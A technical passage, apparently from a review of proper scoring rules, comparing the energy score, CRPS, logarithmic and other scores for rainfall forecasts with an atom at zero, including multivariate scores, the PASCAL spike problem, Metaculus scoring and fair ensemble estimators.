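A likely reason is the number of quantities. When a forecast covers hundreds of nearly independent quantities, any two draws are almost the same distance apart. Over this narrow range, the square root in the distance formula is close to a straight line, so the score behaves much like the version with β = 2, which depends only on the means. Correlation between all quantities makes the distances vary more, and the score is more sensitive to it than to correlation within separate pairs.

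This result is compatible with Ziel and Berk's, whose main experiments had two or three quantities. In a version with nine quantities and only 16 outcomes, the energy score was the only score that reliably identified the true model, but the errors in the wrong models were large. Marcotte and colleagues also found that the detection rate approaches 1 as the missing correlation becomes stronger. In tests based on real data, they fitted a model to solar power production, treated it as the truth and removed all correlations. The energy score detected the missing correlations almost every time. In similar tests with air pollution and electricity data, its detection rates were only 0.34 and 0.35, while the logarithmic score almost always detected the error.

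Reducing β may help, as it usually did in Stock's simulations, which focused on dependence. For mixed forecasts, however, the choice of β must also account for how much weight it gives to atoms.

None of these studies tested forecasts that combine atoms with a continuous part. Scheuerer and Hamill's Poisson counts are discrete. Solar production is exactly zero at night, but Marcotte and colleagues drew their outcomes from a fitted model with a density and did not examine the zeros. The results show which kinds of error the energy score tends to miss, but we cannot apply the percentages or the number of outcomes needed to rainfall.

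### Other scores for several quantities

The variogram score compares the observed difference between each pair of quantities with the difference that the forecast leads us to expect:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(P,y) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\big(|y_i-y_j|^p - E|X_i-X_j|^p\big)^2.$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are nonnegative, and the exponent $p$ is usually 0.5 or 1. The score can be used for distributions with atoms, since it needs only finite moments. Stock gives a short proof that it is proper, using the fact that for each pair, the mean of $|X_i-X_j|^p$ minimises the expected squared error.

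It is not strictly proper, because it uses only these means. When the two wet-or-dry gauges always agree, the honest forecast scores 0 and the independent one scores 0.5, so the score clearly separates the two. (The percentage increase is infinite, which again shows that such percentages mean little.) But a forecast that both gauges are always wet also scores 0, and adding the same amount to every quantity leaves the score unchanged. Adding the CRPS at each gauge removes this flaw, but with continuous amounts, different forms of dependence can still have the same average difference.

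Ziel and Berk propose a score that separates dependence from the individual distributions. They replace each quantity by its position, between 0 and 1, in its own distribution. The joint distribution of these positions, called the copula, describes only the dependence. The score multiplies the average CRPS by the average energy score of the positions. They show that the score is strictly proper when every individual distribution is continuous, but only proper otherwise.

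A dry day has no single position, because the atom at 0 mm makes the distribution function jump from 0 to 0.6. Any position in that range would do, so several copulas fit the same rain forecast. Giving each dry day a random position in the range makes the copula unique again but adds noise.

Even without atoms, the method also has the problem that finding an outcome's position requires its true distribution, which nobody knows. If each forecaster uses their own distribution instead, a wrong forecast can score better than the true one, so Ziel and Berk rank the positions over the whole evaluation period. In their simulation with equally serious errors in mean, variance and correlation, their score gave test statistics of about 2 to 5, compared with 3 to 8 for the ordinary energy score.

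The conditional CRPS applies the CRPS to the forecast for gauge 1, then to the forecast for gauge 2 given the outcome at gauge 1, and adds the two scores. A forecast matches the expected score of the true distribution only if its forecast for gauge 1 is right and its conditional forecast for gauge 2 is right for practically every outcome at gauge 1. Together these determine the joint distribution, so the score is strictly proper if the forecaster specifies the conditional forecasts and the expected scores are finite. In the wet-or-dry example, the honest forecaster scores 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 and the other scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

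The conditional CRPS can handle atoms, and conditioning on a dry day at gauge 1 is especially simple because that event has positive probability. Ensembles are harder to score. If gauge 1 records 3.7 mm, probably no member has exactly that amount, so the ensemble provides no conditional forecast for gauge 2 without some smoothing. The score also depends on which gauge comes first.

| Score | Strictly proper? | Accepts atoms? | Honest forecast, gauges always agree | Independent forecast |
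|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of CRPS | no | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Energy score, β = 1 | yes | yes | 0.354 | 0.427 |
| Variogram score | no | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | no | if the covariance matrix is invertible | undefined | −0.77 |
| Conditional CRPS | yes, if conditional forecasts are specified | yes | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score is undefined for the honest forecast when two gauges always give the same reading. The score uses the inverse of the covariance matrix and the logarithm of its determinant, and neither exists here because the determinant is zero.

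Evaluators can also apply the energy score to small groups of quantities. Ziel and Berk suggest scoring neighbouring pairs, which shows where the forecast gets the dependence wrong. Scoring pairs also avoids the nearly equal distances that arise with many quantities. A sum of scores over all pairs is proper, but for three or more quantities it is not strictly proper, because different joint distributions can have the same pairwise distributions.

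### Quantities with different spreads

Straight-line distance treats a gap of one unit the same in every coordinate. If two points are 100 units apart in one coordinate and 1 unit apart in another, the distance is 100.005, so the smaller gap adds only 0.005. The quantity with the largest spread therefore dominates the energy score, and changing the unit of one quantity can change which forecaster scores better.

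Atoms soften this effect. Suppose a forecast covers rainfall at one gauge and an unrelated yes-or-no event coded as 0 or 1, and the forecaster is wrong only about the probability of the event, reporting $p$ instead of $q$. Then

$$d(P,Q) = (p-q)^2\,E\big[\sqrt{1+G^2}-G\big],$$

where $G$ is the gap between two independent draws of rainfall. The expectation would be 1 if the score covered the event alone. With rainfall in millimetres it is 0.51, and with rainfall in hundredths of a millimetre it is 0.36. It never falls below 0.36, because two draws are both dry with that probability and the rainfall gap is then zero. If every day were wet, the corresponding values would be 0.23 and 0.007, and in the finer unit the score would practically ignore the event.

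The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by a fixed number, such as its standard deviation in past data, before scoring. The evaluator must choose these numbers in advance and use them for every forecaster. Rescaling by known constants loses no information, so the score remains strictly proper.

Dividing the score by the forecast's own standard deviation would remove this property. For one gauge, the honest rainfall forecast has an expected score of 1.6 mm and a standard deviation of 4 mm, so the ratio is 0.4. Multiplying all the forecast amounts by an enormous factor would lower the ratio to about 0.1, because the standard deviation would grow as fast as the penalty.

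The scale also needs care when a quantity is often zero. The median distance from the median, a common robust measure of spread, is zero for a gauge that is dry on 60% of days, so we cannot divide by it. The average distance between two past observations, 3.2 mm in the example, avoids this problem, and dividing by it gives every quantity on its own an expected score of one half under an honest forecast. This scaling gives a gauge in a desert and one in a rainforest equal importance, so a user who cares about the total volume of water may prefer to leave both in millimetres.

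## When is the logarithmic score better, and when does it break down?

The logarithmic score needs a density, and the rainfall forecast has none if we measure sets of outcomes only by their length. It has one if we also count the value 0 mm. A reference measure $\mu$ gives every set of outcomes a size, and a density $f$ relative to $\mu$ is a function whose integral over any set, with respect to $\mu$, equals the probability of that set. If $\mu$ is length plus a point mass of 1 at 0 mm, this means that

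$$P(A) = f(0)\,\mathbf{1}\{0 \in A\} + \int_A f(x)\,dx.$$

The rainfall forecast then has density 0.6 at 0 mm and $0.08\,e^{-x/5}$ at any positive amount $x$. Its logarithmic score is $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$ on a dry day and $-\log 0.08 + 2 = 4.53$ when 10 mm falls.

### If everyone agrees on the atoms

Gneiting and Raftery state that the logarithmic score is strictly proper for all forecasts that have a density relative to the same σ-finite reference measure. (A σ-finite measure is one that we can divide into countably many pieces of finite size.) The proof is short. Let $p$ be the reported density and $q$ the true one. Since $\log x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$,

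$$E\log\frac{p(Y)}{q(Y)} \le E\,\frac{p(Y)}{q(Y)} - 1 \le 0.$$

The expected penalty for reporting $p$ is therefore at least as large as that for reporting $q$, and the penalties are equal only if the densities agree. The argument works for any $\mu$, so it covers mixed forecasts as long as 0 mm is the only value where anyone may place an atom.

Under this measure the score splits into two parts. If a forecaster assigns probability $p$ to a dry day and density $g$ to the amount of rain on a wet day, the penalty is $-\log p$ on a dry day and $-\log(1-p) - \log g(y)$ on a wet day with rainfall $y$. The average loss from a wrong dry probability therefore doesn't depend on how much it rains. Reporting 0.4 instead of 0.6 loses 0.081 on average, whether wet days bring 5 mm or 50 mm. Under the energy score, the same error loses 0.1 mm in the first case and 1 mm in the second.

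The two scores can also rank two mistakes differently. Doubling the wet-day mean to 10 mm loses 0.077 under the logarithmic score, slightly less than the wrong dry probability does. Under the energy score with $\beta = 1$, doubling the mean loses 0.13 mm, more than the wrong dry probability does.

The size of the point mass is arbitrary. A mass of 10 instead of 1 would divide every forecaster's density at zero by 10 and add $\log 10$ to every penalty on a dry day. As with a change of units, the differences between forecasters' scores would stay the same, but the level of the score has no meaning on its own and can be negative.

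| Forecast | Energy score, dry day (mm) | Logarithmic score, dry day | Energy score, 10 mm (mm) | Logarithmic score, 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall forecast | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.94 | 4.53 |
| Dry probability 0.4 instead of 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 5.71 | 4.12 |
| Atom spread over 0 to 0.1 mm | 0.44 | infinite | 6.92 | 4.53 |
| Certain of a dry day | 0 | 0 | 10 | infinite |

The third forecast has no atom, so its density at 0 mm relative to $\mu$ is zero, and the logarithmic score gives it an infinite penalty on the first dry day. The missing atom barely affects the energy score. The infinite penalty is useful if exact zeros matter, but hard to justify if a little rain may be recorded as zero.

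### If atoms may lie anywhere

The method fails when forecasters may choose where to put their atoms. To give every possible atom a density, the reference measure would need a positive point mass at every real number. But a σ-finite measure can have only countably many point masses, and the real numbers are uncountable, so no single reference measure covers all mixed forecasts.

For forecasts that consist only of atoms, we don't need one. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) defines the score directly as minus the logarithm of the probability of the outcome, or infinity if the forecast gives the outcome zero probability, and shows that this is strictly proper for all discrete distributions. But we can't extend the rule to mixed forecasts by using the density wherever there is no atom, because forecasters would again gain by replacing their atoms with narrow peaks of density.

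Gressmann and colleagues discuss two ways to avoid this. One is to treat all outcomes as discrete, since computers store numbers with finite precision. They warn of numerical problems at full machine precision, but a coarse grid agreed in advance avoids them. With cells of 0.1 mm, for example, the forecast always gives a probability for the cell containing the recorded value, and making a peak narrower than a cell doesn't improve the score.

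The other is to smooth the forecast with random noise, add noise from the same distribution to the outcome, and average the logarithmic score over the noise. Smoothing turns every atom into a continuous peak, so all forecasts have ordinary densities. Gressmann and colleagues prove that the result is strictly proper if no two different forecasts become identical after smoothing, which holds for normally distributed noise. If this noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, a forecaster who is certain of a dry day receives a penalty $50d^2$ larger when $d$ mm falls than when the day is dry. The difference is 0.5 for 0.1 mm and 5,000 for 10 mm. The penalties are finite, but they depend heavily on the chosen noise level.

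### Spikes in the PASCAL challenge

When contestants in a 2005 machine-learning competition forecast discrete values with ordinary densities, the logarithmic score encouraged them to put artificially high densities on exactly those values. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this problem emerged at the PASCAL Challenges Workshop in Southampton that April. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) describes the competition's regression and classification tasks, which required probabilistic predictions. The organisers judged both the point predictions and the quality of the probabilities.

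Suppose the outcome is one of the integers from 1 to 20, all equally likely, and forecasts must be densities. One contestant spreads the probability evenly from 0.5 to 20.5, for a density of 0.05 everywhere. Another starts with the same forecast but moves a tenth of the probability into 20 spikes, one on each integer, each a millionth of a unit wide. Each spike holds a probability of 0.005, which adds 0.005 divided by one millionth, or 5,000, to the density there. Whichever integer occurs, the penalty falls from 3.0 to about −8.5, an improvement of $\log(5{,}000/0.05) \approx 11.5$.

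The trick barely worsens the score when it fails. For an outcome between the integers, the density is 0.045 instead of 0.05, which raises the penalty by about 0.1. The spikes therefore improve the average score once about 1% of outcomes are integers, and narrower spikes lower that threshold.

The second contestant arguably deserves some credit for noticing that the outcomes are integers, but the amount of credit depends on the width of the spikes, which has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose a third contestant puts the full, correct probability of 0.05 on each integer, in spikes a millionth wide. A fourth puts only 0.0005 on each, in spikes a billionth wide, and the other 99% on numbers above 1,000. The third scores −10.8 and the fourth −13.1, so the fourth wins even though its forecast is almost entirely wrong.

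The energy score with $\beta = 1$ offers no such gain. In the same example, reporting the true discrete distribution gives an expected score of 3.325, and the evenly spread density scores only 0.0042 worse. Moving a tenth of the probability into spikes recovers 0.0008 of this difference. Making the spikes a thousand times narrower changes the score by less than a millionth, because it moves very little probability a very short distance. A forecaster can recover at most 0.0042 on average, and recovers all of it only by reporting the true distribution.

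Gneiting and Raftery suggest that organisers either use scores based on distribution functions, such as the CRPS, or restrict the possible outcomes to the values that actually occur. With the second option, contestants report 20 probabilities, the penalty for an honest forecast is $\log 20 = 3.0$, and spikes are impossible. However, the organisers must know the values and be willing to reveal them.

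### Should probabilities elsewhere count?

A score is local if it depends only on the probability or density that the forecast gave to what happened. In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo argued that we should judge a scientist's conclusions by "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value". He also proved that, under regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is the only proper local score, apart from a constant factor and a term that doesn't depend on the forecast.

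For outcomes from a list, let the penalty be $s(p_i)$ when outcome $i$ occurs, and let the true probabilities be $q_i$. The forecaster minimises $\sum_i q_i\,s(p_i)$ with the $p_i$ adding up to 1. At the best report, moving a little probability from one outcome to another doesn't change the expected penalty to first order, so $q_i\,s'(p_i)$ must be the same for all $i$. If the best report is the true probabilities, then $p_i = q_i$, so $x\,s'(x)$ has the same value at every probability in the list. With three or more outcomes, this can hold for every such list only if $x\,s'(x)$ is constant, which makes $s(x)$ a multiple of $-\log x$ plus a constant.

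With two outcomes, the condition only links $x$ to $1-x$, and the Brier score satisfies it too. This is why *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) limits the result to more than two outcomes. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) finds further proper scores by letting the penalty also depend on derivatives of the density at the outcome. These scores are of little help with rain because they assume a continuous distribution. The best-known of them, the Hyvärinen score, also does not change if we multiply the density by a constant. If we applied it to the wet part of a rainfall forecast, the score would not depend on whether the chance of rain was 40% or 90%.

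The energy score is not local. Suppose two forecasters both give a dry day probability 0.6, but one expects a mean of 5 mm on wet days and the other 10 mm. On a dry day, both get a logarithmic score of 0.51, but their energy scores are 0.4 mm and 0.8 mm. The second forecaster gets a worse energy score because of the wet-day forecast, which cannot be tested on a dry day.

Du (2020) makes the fullest case against such scores in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. Du points out that a difference in logarithmic scores has a direct meaning. In base 2, a difference of one bit means that one forecast gave the outcome twice the probability that the other did. The score also determines how fast a gambler's wealth grows if they spread all of it over the outcomes in proportion to the forecast probabilities.

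Du's other argument concerns changes of variable. Wind power depends on the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of one can be converted into a forecast of the other. The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores is the same for either variable, but their ranking by CRPS can change. In Du's example, the first of two forecasts has the better CRPS when the wind speed is below 11.5. When both are converted to power, the first is better up to a speed of about 11.9, so the ranking reverses between those speeds.

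The strongest example against the CRPS needs only two atoms. A forecaster gives probability one half each to 0 and 10 mm. If the outcome is 0, the expected distance from a draw to the outcome is 5 mm, half the expected distance between two draws is 2.5 mm, and the score is the difference, 2.5 mm. If the outcome is 5 mm, which the forecast ruled out, every draw is 5 mm away and the score is again 2.5 mm. Du's version uses a density with two smooth humps and a gap between them. The CRPS is then best when the outcome falls on the median, in the middle of the gap, even though the forecast rules out that value.

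The usual reply is that propriety concerns average scores, and that a score ranks forecasts for the same outcome, whereas the example compares outcomes for the same forecast. If the outcome is 0 or 10 mm with equal probability, the score of 2.5 mm is all entropy, and no other forecast does better on average. If the outcome is always 5 mm, the whole 2.5 mm is avoidable, because a forecast of 5 mm scores zero. Comparing the score with those of other forecasts distinguishes the two cases.

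This answers the example as far as honesty is concerned, but not when every available forecast is wrong. Suppose the outcome is 5 mm, and compare the earlier two-atom forecast with a new one that gives probability one half each to 5 and 20 mm. The new forecast gave the outcome a 50% chance but has an energy score of 3.75 mm, while the earlier one ruled the outcome out and has a better (lower) score of 2.5 mm. Whether this ranking is wrong depends on how the forecasts are used. Someone using them to fill a reservoir might well prefer the earlier forecast, because both of its possible amounts are 5 mm off, while the new one could be 15 mm off. Someone who had sold bets on the exact amount would prefer the new forecast.

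A smaller exponent helps with these examples. The table gives the scores of the forecast with atoms at 0 and 10 mm.

| $\beta$ | Outcome 0 mm | Outcome 5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 | 7.91 | 3.27 |

The outcome that the forecast ruled out gets the worse score with $\beta = 0.5$, as we would expect, but a much better score than the other outcome with $\beta = 1.5$. Using $\beta = 0.5$ also reverses the ranking in the reservoir example. The forecast that gave 5 mm a 50% chance then scores 0.97, and the other forecast scores 1.45.

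Setting $\beta = 0.5$ doesn't remove the objection, however. If the second atom were at 40 mm instead of 20 mm, the forecast that ruled out 5 mm would win again. Du shows that a forecast can give the outcome arbitrarily many times more density than a rival does and still get a worse CRPS, and says that similar examples exist for every energy score. Du therefore recommends always reporting the logarithmic score as well. For mixed forecasts, this is good advice only if the atoms are fixed in advance.

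### How harshly should a score treat a miss?

The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to any forecast that ruled out what happened. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes the judgement that, under this rule, giving zero probability to something that is only extremely improbable is "an unforgivable sin". The paper explains this harshness by writing every proper score for a yes-or-no event as a weighted sum of simple scores, one for each probability threshold at which a user might decide to act. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives threshold $\theta$ a weight proportional to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

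The logarithmic score therefore gives errors in small probabilities much more weight than the Brier score does. If the true chance of rain is 1%, a forecaster who reports 0.1% scores worse by 0.014 on average under the logarithmic score than one who reports 1%. That is about the same penalty as for reporting 50% when the true chance is 58%. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the second error is about 80 times that for the first.

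Capping the penalty makes the logarithmic score improper. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, report that the FluSight Challenge, a US influenza forecasting competition, capped it at 10. Consider an event with a small true probability $q$. Reporting $q$ has an expected penalty of about $q\log(1/q) + q$, while reporting zero has an expected penalty of $10q$. Reporting zero is therefore better whenever $q$ is below $e^{-9}$, or about 1 in 8,000. The gain is tiny, but the cap encourages forecasters to assign zero probability to very rare events, which the logarithmic score is supposed to prevent.

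Bracher and colleagues also give an example where the logarithmic score and the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS, rank two forecasts differently without any zero probabilities. The forecasts of hospital beds needed have means of 60 and 80 and standard deviations of about 31 and 27. The actual number is 190, far above both means. The lower forecast has a slightly better logarithmic score, 9.37 to 9.69, because its wider spread and heavier tail make 190 a little more probable. The higher forecast has the better weighted interval score, 87.8 to 103.9.

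A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second. Neither would have been nearly enough, but the second forecast is more useful, so the distance-based score seems right here. Bracher and colleagues add that the logarithmic score may be the better choice if a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

A single extreme day can affect a comparison of forecasts much more under the logarithmic score than under the energy score. In the rainfall example, suppose a second forecast doubles the wet-day mean to 10 mm. When 10 mm falls, it is better than the original by 0.31 under the logarithmic score and by 1.2 mm under the energy score. When 100 mm falls, it is better by 9.3 and 3.6 mm, respectively. The extreme day therefore counts 30 times as much as the 10 mm day under the logarithmic score and three times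 as much under the energy score. For larger amounts, the difference in logarithmic scores keeps growing, while the difference in energy scores never exceeds 3.6 mm.

This makes the logarithmic score more responsive to the tail, but also more dependent on a few days. A good value of either score doesn't guarantee that the forecast's tail is right. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a result that, under weak conditions on the scoring rule, a forecast with a different kind of tail can always be found whose expected score is arbitrarily close to the true distribution's.

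### Fitting a model

Scores can also be used to fit models, by choosing the parameters that minimise the average penalty on past data. With the logarithmic score, this is maximum likelihood estimation, which Waghmare and Ziegel note is asymptotically optimal under mild conditions. With enough data and a correct model, no other standard method gives more precise estimates.

Suppose we know that wet-day amounts in the rainfall model are exponential and must estimate the dry probability and the wet-day mean from independent days. Maximum likelihood uses the share of dry days and the average amount on wet days. In large samples, minimising the energy score with $\beta = 1$ requires about 31% more days than maximum likelihood to estimate the dry probability equally well, and 19% more to estimate the mean. The energy score treats 0.1 mm of rain almost like a dry day, although under this model any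 positive amount shows for certain that the day was wet.

The advantage shrinks or reverses when the data contain errors. Suppose 100 wet days average 5 mm and someone types 500 mm instead of 5.0 mm for one of them. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the mean rises by almost 5 mm, roughly doubling. The minimum-energy estimate rises by only about 0.15 mm, because any single day has a bounded effect on it.

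### A logarithmic scheme in use

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a logarithmic score for quantities that may have both continuous and discrete parts, and its rules deal with most of the problems above. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* treats scores as rewards, so a higher density at the outcome gives a higher score. For continuous questions, the platform adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast and limits how sharp a forecast can be. This keeps densities between 0.01 and about 35, on a scale where a flat forecast over the whole range has density 1.

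These limits keep every score finite. At any moment, a forecast can score at most $\log 100 = 4.6$ below a flat forecast and about $\log 35 = 3.6$ above it. In the example with 20 integers, spikes could therefore gain at most 3.6 instead of 11.5. Metaculus removes most of this gain by scoring questions with discrete answers on probabilities instead of densities. It assigns each answer a probability of at least 0.01 divided by the number of possible answers within the range, or 0.0005 for 20 integers.

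A floor under the density differs from FluSight's cap on the penalty. If forecasters choose among curves that already include the floor, the floor only excludes some forecasts, and the score remains strictly proper for the rest. If the platform adds the 0.01 after a forecaster has entered a curve, the best entry is slightly sharper than the forecaster's belief. For example, someone who believes the density is 2 at some value should enter 2.01. The distortion is negligible in practice, and Metaculus describes the score as proper.

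For outcomes outside the range, Metaculus collects only the total probability below the lower bound and the total above the upper bound. If the outcome falls outside, Metaculus scores the total for that side like the answer to a yes-or-no question, which in effect treats each side as an atom.

A question about rain can use this by starting its range just above zero. A dry day then falls below the range, and the score depends directly on the probability given to it, say 0.6. If the range instead runs from 0 to 50 mm, the density limit of 35 on Metaculus's scale is 0.7 per millimetre, so a forecaster must spread that 0.6 over at least 0.86 mm. By starting the range above zero, the question's author fixes the atom for every forecaster, just as the reference measure does. The upper bound has to be high enough to include every amount whose size matters, because with a bound of 50 mm, 51 mm and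 500 mm both count only as "above the range".

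## How is the score computed from samples?

The energy score combines two expected distances, and we can estimate both from random draws. Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be $m$ draws from the forecast. Their average distance to the outcome estimates the first term. To estimate the distance between two independent draws, we can average over all $m^2$ pairs, including those that match a draw with itself, or only over the $m(m-1)$ pairs of different draws:

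$$\begin{aligned} \mathrm{ES}_{\text{unadjusted}} &= \frac1m\sum_{i}\|x_i-y\|^\beta - \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|^\beta, \\ \mathrm{ES}_{\text{fair}} &= \frac1m\sum_{i}\|x_i-y\|^\beta - \frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|^\beta. \end{aligned}$$

The double sum has the same value in both lines, because every draw is at distance zero from itself. Only the divisor differs.

Take a rain ensemble with the five members 0, 0, 0, 2 and 8 mm, and let $\beta = 1$.

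| Pair of members | Number of pairs | Distance (mm) | Total (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 and 8 | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 and 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The distances between pairs of members add up to 36 mm. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it is 72 mm. For spread, the unadjusted score subtracts 72/50 = 1.44 mm and the fair score subtracts 72/40 = 1.8 mm. On a dry day the members are on average 2 mm from the outcome, so the unadjusted score is 0.56 mm and the fair score is 0.20 mm. If 5 mm falls, the average distance is 4.2 mm and the scores are 2.76 mm and 2.40 mm, respectively.

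The three zeros need no special handling. Pairs of zeros simply contribute a distance of zero.

### The bias of the unadjusted score

Suppose the draws are independent and come from a distribution $P$. Of the $m^2$ pairs, $m$ match a draw with itself and contribute nothing. The unadjusted score therefore subtracts, on average,

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2m^2}\,E\|X-X'\|^\beta = \Big(1-\frac1m\Big)H(P),$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the score. The exact score subtracts all of $H(P)$, so

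$$E\big[\mathrm{ES}_{\text{unadjusted}}\big] = \mathrm{ES}_\beta(P,y) + \frac{H(P)}{m}.$$

The excess does not depend on the outcome. In the rainfall example the entropy is 1.6 mm, so with 10 draws the excess is 0.16 mm and an honest forecaster's score averages 1.76 mm. The fair score does not have this bias. *Ensemble forecasts*, also in the scoringrules documentation, gives the same correction for kernel scores in general.

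The unadjusted score favours samples from distributions that are too narrow, because the excess grows with the forecast's spread. It gives a credit of $c = \tfrac12(1-1/m)$ times the expected distance between draws and, as calculated earlier, any credit other than one half distorts the best report. If the true chance of a dry day is 0.6, a forecaster who must submit random draws does best by sampling with a dry probability of 0.67 for ten draws, 0.75 for five and 1 for two. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives a similar result for a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, where the best standard deviation to sample with is 0.38 for two draws, 0.63 for four and 0.79 for eight.

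### Is the ensemble the forecast or a sample from it?

The unadjusted score has no bias if the ensemble itself is the forecast, because it is then the exact energy score of a distribution that gives each member probability $1/m$. The fair score is the right one if the ensemble is a random sample and we want to evaluate the distribution it was drawn from. Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value, over both the sample and the outcome, is best when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome.

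The wrong choice can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose one draws 10 members from the true rainfall distribution, and the other draws 50 from a distribution with a dry probability of 0.4 instead of the true 0.6.

| Forecaster | Members | Expected unadjusted score (mm) | Expected fair score (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 10 | 1.760 | 1.600 |
| Dry probability 0.4 | 50 | 1.742 | 1.700 |

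The wrong distribution gets the better unadjusted score because its sample is larger. This ranking is correct for users who treat the sample members as the complete forecast, but not for anyone who wants to know which model is better.

In practice, the unadjusted and fair scores often rank forecasts in the same order. For seasonal rain forecasts from the ECMWF and Météo-France, Ferro reports unadjusted scores of 51 and 42 mm per month and fair scores of 49 and 39. The effect of sample size matters more when the number of draws varies. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) found that the unadjusted energy score of its weather model kept improving up to 256 draws, and noted that such gains need careful interpretation. More draws would improve the score somewhat even if the model stayed the same. The paper reported no known fair version for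 several quantities, but changing the divisor gives a fair score in any number of dimensions. *STIPP* (2026) uses the fair energy score for forecasts in the French Alps.

scoringrules treats the ensemble as the forecast by default, on the grounds that users usually have to decide from the members alone. Its documentation also notes the drawback that an ensemble read this way rules out anything beyond its largest member. Ferro thinks that forecasters rarely intend this reading.

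The fair score is only suitable for random samples, because a forecaster who can choose the members can exploit it. For the unadjusted CRPS, Ferro cites a result by Bröcker that the best members are the quantiles at levels $(i-\tfrac12)/m$. For the rainfall forecast with five members, these quantiles are 0, 0, 0, 1.4 and 6.9 mm. This ensemble has an expected unadjusted score of 1.65 mm, compared with 1.92 mm for five random draws. Its expected fair score is 1.34 mm, which is better than the true distribution's 1.6 mm.

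Raising the largest member never worsens the fair CRPS. If we change the 8 mm in the worked example to 800 mm, the fair score on a dry day is still 0.20 mm, while the unadjusted score rises from 0.56 to 32.24 mm. At each threshold, the fair score penalises pairs of members that are both on the wrong side, so a single wrong member adds no penalty. This does no harm on average when the members are random draws, because a distribution that produces absurd amounts will sometimes produce two of them in the same ensemble and be penalised.

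The members must also be independent, given the information behind the forecast. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studies corrections that adjust each member using the ensemble mean, which makes the members depend on one another. For ten normally distributed members whose spread is already right, with half of the outcome's variance predictable, Roberts's formulas imply that minimising the fair CRPS would stretch the members' deviations from their mean by 23%. The score improves even though the ensemble is now too spread out. Roberts avoids the problem with a neural network that corrects each member separately.

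Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard method for fitting Bayesian models, also produces dependent draws. But in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) consider fair scores less helpful for this method because it usually produces thousands of draws. With 5,000 independent draws, the excess in the rainfall example would be 0.0003 mm.

### Computing cost

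An ensemble of 1,000 members has 499,500 different pairs. For a single quantity with $\beta = 1$, sorting makes it unnecessary to go through them. In ascending order, the $i$-th value $x_{(i)}$ is the larger one in $i-1$ pairs and the smaller one in $m-i$ pairs, so

$$\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j| = \sum_{i=1}^m (2i-m-1)\,x_{(i)}.$$

For the five-member ensemble, the multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the sum is 2 × 2 + 4 × 8 = 36 mm, as before. Equal values can go in any order. Because the values must be sorted, the computing time grows like $m\log m$, only slightly faster than $m$.

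The fair CRPS is just as fast to compute, since it needs the same sum. *Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression* (Kelen, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a sorted formula for it as new, but scoringrules cites a 2016 paper by Taillardat and colleagues as the source of an equivalent one. *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (2017) had already used the fair CRPS to score rain forecasts.

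Points in several dimensions have no such order, so computing the general energy score requires using all pairs of draws, and doubling the number of draws quadruples the work. A faster estimate matches each draw with only one other. It is still unbiased, but noisier.

### Closed forms

Some forecasts can be scored without draws. Jordan and colleagues' R package computes the exact CRPS for normal, logistic and Student's t distributions censored at either end or both. For some versions of these distributions, the user can set the probability of the atom at each limit separately. The package also covers uniform and generalized Pareto distributions with atoms (the latter are common in models of extremes). For all these families, it offers the logarithmic score only for versions without atoms.

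The censored normal distribution shows how such formulas arise. Suppose a model replaces the negative values of a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ by zero. Thresholds below zero then contribute nothing to the CRPS, so we can subtract their part from the ordinary normal formula. With $w = (y-\mu)/\sigma$ and $z = -\mu/\sigma$, the score for $y \ge 0$ is

$$\begin{aligned}\sigma\Big[&w\,(2\Phi(w)-1)+2\varphi(w)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\pi} \\ &- z\,\Phi(z)^2-2\varphi(z)\Phi(z)+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\Phi(\sqrt2\,z)\Big],\end{aligned}$$

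where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and distribution function. If $\sigma$ is 5 mm and the atom has probability 0.6, the score on a dry day is 0.33 mm.

*Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) derives a closed form for the energy score of a mixture of $K$ normal distributions. Computing it takes about $K^2$ operations, far fewer than comparing all pairs in a large sample.

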